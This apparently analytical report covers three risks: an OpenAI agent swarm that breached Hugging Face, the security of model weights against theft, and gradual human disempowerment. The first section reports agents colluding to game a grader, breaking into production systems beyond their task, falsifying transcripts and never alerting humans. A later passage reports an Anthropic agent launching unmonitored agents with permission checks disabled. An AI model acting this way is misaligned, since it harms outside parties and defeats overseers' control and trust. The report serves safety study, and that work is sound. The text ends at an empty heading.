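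One agent became the main coordinator of this work. It had the same task as the founder of the board but a much larger computing budget, and it took over the founder's notes. It gave out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided and passed on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents set up mailboxes, appointed owners for shared tools and vetoed each other's plans. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

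The agents colluded against their developer but did not always coordinate well. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off an unwanted action.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to get private data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

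Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th and disclosed the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until the 19th.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 89 as hoping to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though the investigators did not check these labels in detail. Stealing answers would have been of little use to agents that already had the hidden text and had decided their task was impossible.

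The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it". A few held back. One refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious, and another vetoed an email to the owner of a private dataset because it would be manipulative. None tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered it.

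Anderson concedes that the group may not have corrupted well-behaved agents. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the members were probably more willing than average to break rules. The group still made them more dangerous. In one project, agents set traps that sent back information about the grader after they had submitted an answer and stopped running, so an agent working alone could never have used it. A single agent would also have had to find its own way into Hugging Face, whereas most of the 700 followed others.

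The investigation has important gaps. OpenAI limited it to the main events of the attack, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. It did not cover the message boards in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were also so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and the researchers can't rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record. These falsifications were small and obvious tests, but a safeguard that depends on reading transcripts would fail if agents learned to falsify them well.

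### The charge of neglect

Researchers had described the main dangers well before July. Besides the report by Hammond and colleagues, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had described both rogue swarms and attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had warned that interactions among agents could spread the effects of cyber incidents unpredictably.

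Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became a public example early in 2026. Some of its agents discussed improving themselves, acquiring computing power and evading oversight. Nobody could verify what they reported about their own behaviour, so Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents would do. But it showed that agents would exchange risky ideas in large numbers if they had somewhere to post them.

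OpenAI had better evidence from its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on. Anderson believes OpenAI cleared the first message board without detecting it, but OpenAI gives a more damaging account, in which its staff had identified the board on 27 June and did not treat it as a reason to stop.

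Some critics argue that groups of agents are under-guarded because safety researchers have long pictured the main danger as one superintelligent system and treated groups as a secondary problem. Multi-agent safety accounts for about 2% of safety papers at the main conferences, and none of the four largest developers' frameworks has a threshold for multi-agent risks, which is consistent with this explanation.

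Anderson's most specific evidence is that, by his count in August 2026, system cards contained only two kinds of multi-agent test. These were Vending Bench Arena, which measures how agents treat competitors, and some basic tests of group abilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The failures in July involved agents readily taking orders from strangers or joining in when others broke the rules. Neither Anderson nor OpenAI mentions any earlier test for these behaviors.

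The count leaves out tests that developers publish elsewhere. Anthropic's experiment with the three agents, for example, appeared in a separate article on 13 August, two weeks before Anderson's. The count also predates the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. And Anderson has an interest in the conclusion, since his article ends by inviting researchers to apply for jobs on the problem. Even so, if a system card has no tests of groups, the argument for releasing the model depends on agents behaving the same way in groups as they do alone, which the events of July make hard to believe.

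Some of the missing precautions were also easy to take. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for a store that was not designed to keep its users apart. Separate stores might have prevented the message board, and stopping the run in June would have caused only some delay. By the marginal test, this is strong evidence that OpenAI neglected basic safeguards for groups of agents, because a little more effort would have removed a good deal of risk. It is weaker evidence that the whole field should do far more theoretical research on such groups.

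### How much danger does a group add?

OpenAI's main defence is that the agents were not running under normal conditions. It had switched off the filters, system prompts (standing instructions) and automatic reviews that it uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the attack, restoring its products' instructions and software cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

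This is a good argument about customers' agents, though OpenAI ran those tests on a failure it already understood. It is weaker as a defence of the company's research systems. Security monitoring was still working there and raised alarms in June and July, but these led to an incomplete repair. After OpenAI closed the old channel, agents found a new one in about a day. The repair had not changed their training, so they still tended to look for each other.

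Other evidence suggests that bad behaviour doesn't spread very easily between agents. According to Anderson, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found the risk easy to mitigate at present. A simple model shows why modest safeguards could be enough. Suppose each agent that picks up a harmful idea passes it on to R others, on average. If R is below one, an idea that starts with one agent reaches 1/(1 − R) agents in total. That is two agents when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. At 1.2, the idea could spread through most of the group. A filter that blocked a third of transmissions would bring 1.2 down to 0.8, and the idea would reach about five agents.

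A message board is a harder case, because one post can reach hundreds of agents. If a post would persuade 300 agents, a filter that protected 99% of them would still leave three persuaded, and each could post again. Anderson suspects that the experiments did not reproduce the kinds of ideas that would spread in a real group. He also mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues on influence through hidden associations, which would be harder for a filter to detect.

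Anthropic's results also cast doubt on the idea that groups are especially capable. Anthropic compared a coordinated group with independent agents that each searched a different part of the same code. The group and the independent agents found similar numbers of security flaws for the same amount of text processed. The simplest explanation is that many flaws are each contained in one part of the code, so an agent can find them without help.

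But a group of agents can be more dangerous than a single agent that is equally efficient. A thousand agents working for one day can do roughly as much as one agent working for almost three years, at the same cost, but defenders have only a day to react. Real break-ins also tend to require several weaknesses in different places, so it helps if one agent can tell another what to look for. Wijk and colleagues thought the July group had reached some milestones that even a single agent running for a very long time would probably have missed. They were less sure that coordination helped overall, because the agents never found a general way to fool the grader and may have distracted each other.

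### Groups and the risk of takeover

Much of the discussion after July was about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people. Oak Hu and Alex Mallen argued in August that swarms were starting to pose an indirect risk of takeover. Platformer reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport thought that many commentators had overreacted because stories about superintelligent AI breaking free had prepared them to see that happening.

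Newport has a point about the agents' aims, since they were trying to pass a test and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they wanted power for its own sake. Cotra's estimate is a personal impression, and the remaining distance might be much harder to cover. But a group of agents that will break into anything that might help with its task could cause a disaster without grand aims.

Anderson expects swarms to become more ambitious. An agent with a modest goal can usually achieve it alone, while one with a large goal needs help and has more reason to recruit others. Attempts to remove swarms will also tend to leave the persistent and secretive ones. The July incident supports the idea that agents recruit when they need help, because they mostly looked for others after getting stuck. It does not support the idea that goals grow over time, since this group was still trying to fool the grader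 when most of its members stopped.

The critics who say safety work fixates on single systems think the takeover debate repeats the mistake. They are partly right. Anyone worried about takeover would also want better isolation and monitoring of groups, so much of the practical work is the same. But that worry gives little reason to study miscoordination and conflict, in which no agent seizes control. If thousands of agents from different companies managed an electricity market and reacted to each other's mistakes, they could cause blackouts without any of them disobeying an instruction. No incident on that scale has happened yet.

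### New funding and tests

In June 2026, before the attack, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences had already launched a funding programme called *Scaling AI safety for a multi-agent world*. Governments have started to produce guidance too. The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on agents that belong to a single organisation, which covers controls for failures in their interaction and lists open problems.

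After the July attack, OpenAI created a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The test would help catch the final step of that attack but would not directly measure how a group forms or recruits.

A more direct test would give an agent an ordinary task and let it discover a message board where other agents are already breaking the rules. Testers could vary the number of rule-breakers, record how often the agent joins in, and check whether it ever tells a human. Anderson notes that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. A developer could therefore run this test before and after such training to measure the training's effect.

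## Are model weights protected well enough against theft?

Filters, monitoring and isolated test environments work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards. The leading developers seem fairly well defended against ordinary criminals, but not against spies working for a powerful state. Anthropic admits this about itself, and it recommends stronger security for the industry than Anthropic itself appears to have.

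### What a thief gets

A chatbot may refuse to help with a weapon because of a filter around the model or because of the model's own training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter, and can weaken the trained refusals by training the model a little more on examples in which it complies. The developer can close a customer's account or withdraw a product, but it can't recall a stolen copy or see what people do with it.

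Developers spend billions of dollars to produce the most powerful models, and anyone who steals the weights gets much of the resulting ability without paying for it, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* points out. The thief still needs suitable chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. A criminal gang might be able to run a few copies, while a state could run thousands.

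### RAND's five levels

The usual standard for model weight security is the set of five security levels (SLs) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

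| Level | Attackers that the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading hacking organisations, mainly state agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

The top two levels differ partly in how badly the attacker wants the weights. A state may be able to defeat SL4 defences but save its best methods for a few targets. The weights of the world's most capable model could easily be among those targets, so even SL4 might not be enough.

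Later work has extended the scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies it to the techniques for building better models, listing 44 ways to attack and defining five levels of its own. These techniques are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for AI data centres.

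### What the companies have and what they promise

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. The newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said that neither was fully at SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

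According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's current standard, ASL-3, covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

The risk report lists ten controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. The speed limits give the company more time to notice a theft. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Nine days may not be a wide margin, since OpenAI took about eight days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

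Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and didn't say which six controls they apply to, so readers can't judge how strong the controls are.

Anthropic promises less security than it recommends for the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of July 2026, says that the industry would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model reaches the threshold for automated research or for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic itself promises at least ASL-3 protections against novel weapons, but no particular security level for automated research. It met the automated-research threshold in November, so if the Financial Times is right, its security is now at least one level below its own recommendation.

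The timing is also bad, because Anthropic's target date for a major hardening of its systems, 1 July 2027, is nearly eight months after the threshold was reached. The date comes from its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals. In May 2026, the company doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much this would reduce productivity, but it had not focused on physical security to match. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

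OpenAI's commitment is broader but vague. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires extra security during development for any model at the Critical threshold, even if the company never releases it. Astra reached that threshold for hacking in September. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article written earlier in the year, found that companies gave few or no details about what this extra security would involve or when they would apply it. According to Newsit, OpenAI told the Financial Times that security is a core priority and that its several layers of protection include AI.

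Little of this has had an independent public check. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did review the section on automated research, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had patched only some of them by August.

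The Financial Times report covers only two companies. For the others, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up auditing for its safety framework. Without such audits, outsiders would have to trust the companies about any security level they announced.

### Break-ins and distillation

None of the known intrusions at frontier developers in 2026 appears to have reached a model's weights. In March, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files in an unsecured store, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In September, the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business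 Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

In the most worrying case, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. The contractors depended on Anthropic to run the model. If they had taken the weights, closing the route would not have stopped them from using it.

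Exploiting these lapses did not require a state's resources, so they cast some doubt on the companies' defences even at SL3. But a store of draft web pages has much weaker protection than weights, so a lapse there doesn't prove that the weights are poorly protected. The lack of known weight thefts is also weak evidence of safety, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to announce the theft.

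Many complaints about stolen AI concern distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the US Congress. If the accusations are true, the companies violated the terms of service but did not take any weights.

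Distillation produces a different model that imitates the original only as well as the collected answers allow, and it can't copy a model that outsiders can't query. Stealing the weights gives the thief the original model with all its abilities, including any that filters hide from customers.

The defences against distillation also differ from those against theft. Anthropic limits distillation by rewriting some of the intermediate text that Claude produces, because that text is especially useful for training an imitator. In tests, models trained on the rewritten transcripts gained clearly less ability in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them. It also expects that each legitimate or semi-legitimate route it closes will make stealing the weights more attractive, so success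 against distillation would increase the need for security.

### The four-month argument

The main reason to worry less about theft is that similar models soon become available for free. Some developers publish their weights, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A criminal who could download an equivalent model four months later would gain only those months by stealing one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's open models are closing the gap with the United States.

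I think this is a good argument about a criminal who steals a fully released model. It suggests that better security would delay most misuse rather than prevent it, though the delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic held Claude Mythos 5 back from general release while selected organisations used its hacking ability to secure critical software. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it at ten hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. At that speed, a thief could do a lot of damage in four months.

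The argument is weaker for models that the public can't use. If Epoch's four months run from a model's release, a thief who steals the model before then gains a longer lead. OpenAI had GPT-4 six months before releasing it. With today's lag, someone who stole a model that early would be ten months ahead of the open-weight models. Some models never come out. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

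It is unclear how much Model 2 would add to a thief's lead. Thezvi estimates that it is only about a month of progress ahead on one general index. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi suspects that the general index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work. So a single average can hide a much longer lead in the particular ability a thief wants.

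A released model may have abilities that its users never see. Claude Fable 5, which the public can use, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is available by invitation only. The two differ in their filters. OpenAI similarly limits Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A thief who stole the weights of either company's public model would also get the abilities that the company withholds from the public.

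In a race between states, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government estimate that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months, so open-weight models lag by about one doubling. A state that repeatedly stole new models could stay level with the leader instead of staying one doubling behind. If the models could also automate research, the state could use each stolen model to improve its own. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run but would not remove the advantage.

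The US government already treats access to some models as a security matter. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 under an export-control directive in June 2026, within days of its release. Such an order could not stop a thief from running a stolen copy. In December, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. If unreleased models helped to make those discoveries, a state that stole them might be able to repeat the work in secret.

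The four-month figure may not last either. If Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation, as the American companies allege, better defences against it would leave open models further behind and make a stolen model worth more.

### Who pays for protection

Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights. A competitor with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training, and a criminal could demand a ransom. This is probably why companies design their defences to stop corporate spies and criminals.

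A company has less commercial reason to protect its weights when most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose a theft by a state would cost the company $20 billion and the rest of the world $200 billion. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would reduce the yearly chance of such a theft from 10% to 4%, but would slow the company's research at a cost of $3 billion a year. The move would save the company an average of $1.2 billion a year, which is less than it costs, but would save society as a whole $13.2 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but Rosen told the Financial Times that adequate protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development.

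Insiders are a second weak point. Anthropic says developers of models that automate research should restrict even their chief executives and most privileged engineers. A company has little commercial incentive to guard against the people who run it.

The insider could also be a model. AISI's tests show that models have some of the skills they would need to copy themselves elsewhere, and thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could stop future models from doing so. An incident at Anthropic supports his doubt. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no records to confirm it. It discovered the unmonitored agents only because of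 the deletions, which would not have occurred if an agent had just copied a file.

Protection against states is clearly too weak for models at these thresholds, but how much each further improvement would reduce the risk is less clear. A determined state will look for the weakest of the 38 ways in, so closing 30 may achieve little if the other eight stay open. The risk might fall only slightly until most of the work is complete, then drop sharply. Some of the work also needs government help. Rosen wants companies to get classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, while Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks that companies could do much more themselves and that the government should require it.

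*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a less disruptive way to start. Companies would list every model they use internally, including versions without safeguards, and apply stronger security first to those more dangerous than their best public model. The added security would then reduce productivity on fewer projects and protect the models for which the four-month argument is weakest.

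## Does anyone guard against gradual disempowerment?

Unlike thefts, break-ins and disobedient agents, which somebody would want to stop, gradual disempowerment could happen while every AI system did its job and every customer was satisfied. A few researchers have begun to define and measure it, but none of the four largest developers has set a threshold for it. Governments hold most of the tools that could prevent it. Critics dispute whether it is a separate route to catastrophe or a slower version of dangers that already have other names.

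### The argument, premise by premise

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well. It is partly because people act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. A less obvious reason is that these institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. A café sells coffee because customers have money, which they have mainly because someone pays them to work.

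AI could weaken this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. If AI can do both kinds of work, most people could lose their wages, much of their spending power and the leverage that comes from being able to strike. Even the most brutal governments of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet their basic needs. A state that ran on AI might survive without meeting those needs.

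Each step towards such a state can look sensible to whoever takes it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer whose owner wants to keep the staff. A competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must replace the staff or go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy an AI worker without years of training and owes it no minimum wage. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to acquire, which makes AI even more likely to replace them.

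Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses in one area would then worsen losses in others. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and then automate further.

In the milder outcome of gradual disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities. Either would have to be irreversible to count as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence, and they permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. The second is harder to establish, since a country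 can depend completely on electricity, for example, and still be able to change who runs the power stations.

### A state that no longer needs wages

Suppose a country's finances change like this over 20 years (the figures are invented and ignore inflation):

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | $150 billion | $30 billion |
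| Company profits | $200 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Tax on profits, at 25% | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Total revenue | $200 billion | $280 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 11% |

The government has grown richer, but it has less reason to invest in its citizens. A training programme that cost $1 billion and raised wages by $5 billion used to bring in $1.5 billion in tax. Now there are few jobs to train for, so the same programme raises wages by only $1 billion and brings in $0.3 billion. A $1 billion subsidy for a data centre's power supply raises profits by $6 billion and brings in $1.5 billion. The finance ministry can choose to fund the power supply over training every year, even if nobody wants to harm the public.

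Citizens also lose leverage. A year-long strike by a tenth of the workforce would now cost the government $3 billion in wage tax, about 1% of its revenue, down from $15 billion, or 7.5%. If machines also do most of the work of the army and police, the government no longer needs citizens to fight for it or enforce its laws.

Workers have lost $280 billion in after-tax pay. The government could replace all of it by raising the tax on profits from 25% to 45%, provided that profits didn't fall. The remaining problem is that workers would then rely on the government for this income when it no longer depends on them.

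Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't need most of their citizens' taxes. The comparison is useful but doesn't prove that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work, so it is only a partial counterexample.

### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Gradual disempowerment depends on ordinary abilities, such as preparing a budget or answering customers, which a model can have without crossing any capability threshold. Filters screen for forbidden requests, but replacing a department with software is legal. A monitor would also have no reason to flag an agent that followed its instructions.

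No single developer is responsible for gradual disempowerment. If one company refused to automate a finance ministry, another could sell the ministry a similar model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the risk as having no single agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. AI safety work is mostly upstream, and the counts of safety papers have no category for gradual disempowerment.

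Keeping a person in charge of each decision, the usual remedy, can also become a formality. *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, a commentator's essay, reports that AI agents at the American power company AES cut an audit process from 14 days to one hour. A person is still involved but has far less time to examine the work.

### Seizure of power and drift

A small group could also deliberately use AI to take over a country, as in Apollo's second scenario. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this requires a plan and people willing to carry it out, so controls on who may use the best models could stop it. Between the two is a third possibility, in which most people slowly lose influence through markets and politics while the owners of capital and the heads of governments keep theirs. Power would then be concentrated in a few hands without anyone having seized it.

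The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the third possibility but doubts that the process would go on to disempower everyone. Its rough guess is that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Its economic objection is that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. So it doesn't follow directly that people who earn no wages would have no income, though this is less reassuring for someone who owns no shares. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people may leave so many decisions to AI that they own their companies in name only. But that harms the owners only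 if the AI makes decisions they would reject, which brings the objection back to misalignment.

### Could AI advise people to keep their power?

The people at the top would presumably have truthful and extremely capable AI advisers. The essay asks why the presidents of the United States and China and a few dozen other leaders would keep competing after such an adviser told them they were about to lose everything. Because there are few of them, they could probably agree to stop.

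But advice only helps if somebody wants it, and an assistant that respects its user's wishes will also respect a wish not to hear bad news. The essay sketches a world in which this goes wrong, and describes it as more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies build advanced models, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it serves people's true interests imperfectly, and using it gives people a competitive advantage. They adopt ideas that justify using it, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone's. Most customers choose assistants that play down the danger, and the minority who insist on honest ones fall behind.

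Even good advice can make people dependent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for this:

Disempowerment at time t = V(alone) − E[V(with the adviser, at time t)]

The first term is what the person could have achieved without the adviser. The second is what they can expect to achieve after dealing with it, judged by their original goals. If someone could have reached 60 points alone and can expect 75 with advice, the index is −15, so the adviser has helped. But the paper also assumes that as the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less by acting independently of the advice. Someone who now gets 75 points might manage only 30 if the advice became unreliable. The paper leaves out changes in a person's goals, which are central to the forum essay's scenario.

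The essay also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, rejects this view, arguing that citizens don't lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgement, so they shouldn't lose it to a machine either. The disagreement is about whether self-government matters apart from its results, so more evidence won't settle it.

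### Missing detail and missing resistance

Critics find the scenario too abstract. They ask which decision would harm a head of state who could foresee the harm, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to reverse course. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and change how they think about AI, which could slow the process or reverse it.

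In the invented country, workers losing $280 billion a year would surely protest long before the 20 years were over. That makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička thinks the conflict could be the greater disruption. It could also begin before the technology arrives, because people will react to what they expect AI to do.

A slow process should also leave time to respond. The forum essay suggests postponing most of the work until the problem is easier to understand and better AI can help solve it. It adds that slightly misaligned AI may not stay that way for long, since millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and might either solve it or fail badly. But people lose leverage while they wait. Voters in the invented country could demand a share of company profits most effectively while the government still got three-quarters of its revenue from their wages.

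On balance, the critics are right that nobody has shown how well-aligned AI would disempower everyone, including the most powerful people. Their objections are much weaker against the claim that nearly everyone else could slowly lose influence.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of gradual disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four authors defined three ways a conversation could disempower someone: by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

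Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude typically confirmed users' suspicions that they were being persecuted or their claims to be prophets. Severe potential for distorted moral judgements or actions was less common, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software.

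The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. These rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorting users' beliefs.

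The true rates could be higher or lower. The study analysed each conversation on its own, so it would miss a user who regretted something later and never mentioned it to Claude. It could also overcount. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a "severe" rating would meet that standard even if the human chose "moderate". The results also cover only Anthropic's product, and the company has released several newer models since.

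In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed over that time, so Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause. Users gave conversations with disempowering potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models only to please users could make the problem worse. When the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training, it did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

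None of this measures people's influence over the economy or the state. Someone could get excellent, honest advice from Claude and still lose their job to it. But the researchers suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete everyone else while producing work that doesn't reflect the people's values, important institutions could drift before AI replaces the people entirely. They don't test whether this is happening.

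### What to measure

RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose more direct indicators in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They recommend tracking how many members of a group with the power to settle a decision are human. They also want organisations to check whether people could take decisions back from AI if necessary, which requires keeping staff with the right expertise. A tax office could test this by processing a sample of cases without AI each year.

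In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a RAND interview carried by Homeland Security News Wire, Boudreaux describes three ways people could lose control of decisions. Automation can remove people from a decision, AI systems can in effect become voting members of the group, or AI systems can choose which options people see. He considers the last the subtlest, because people don't miss options they never knew about. Counting human votes wouldn't reveal this either. If an AI selected three plans from 50 and a committee of ten people chose among them, the decision would still look fully human.

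Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A fall in the override rate from 10% to 1% could mean that the recommendations have improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading them. An organisation could find out which by planting a few bad recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

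Research on remedies is at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority, and says that even for military AI, the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines the problem. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that developers and their customers should build in steps where a person must stop and think. For individual users, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches an AI-literacy course to the patterns in the Claude study, but its author made the match after reading the study and calls part of it speculative.

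### Who should be responsible?

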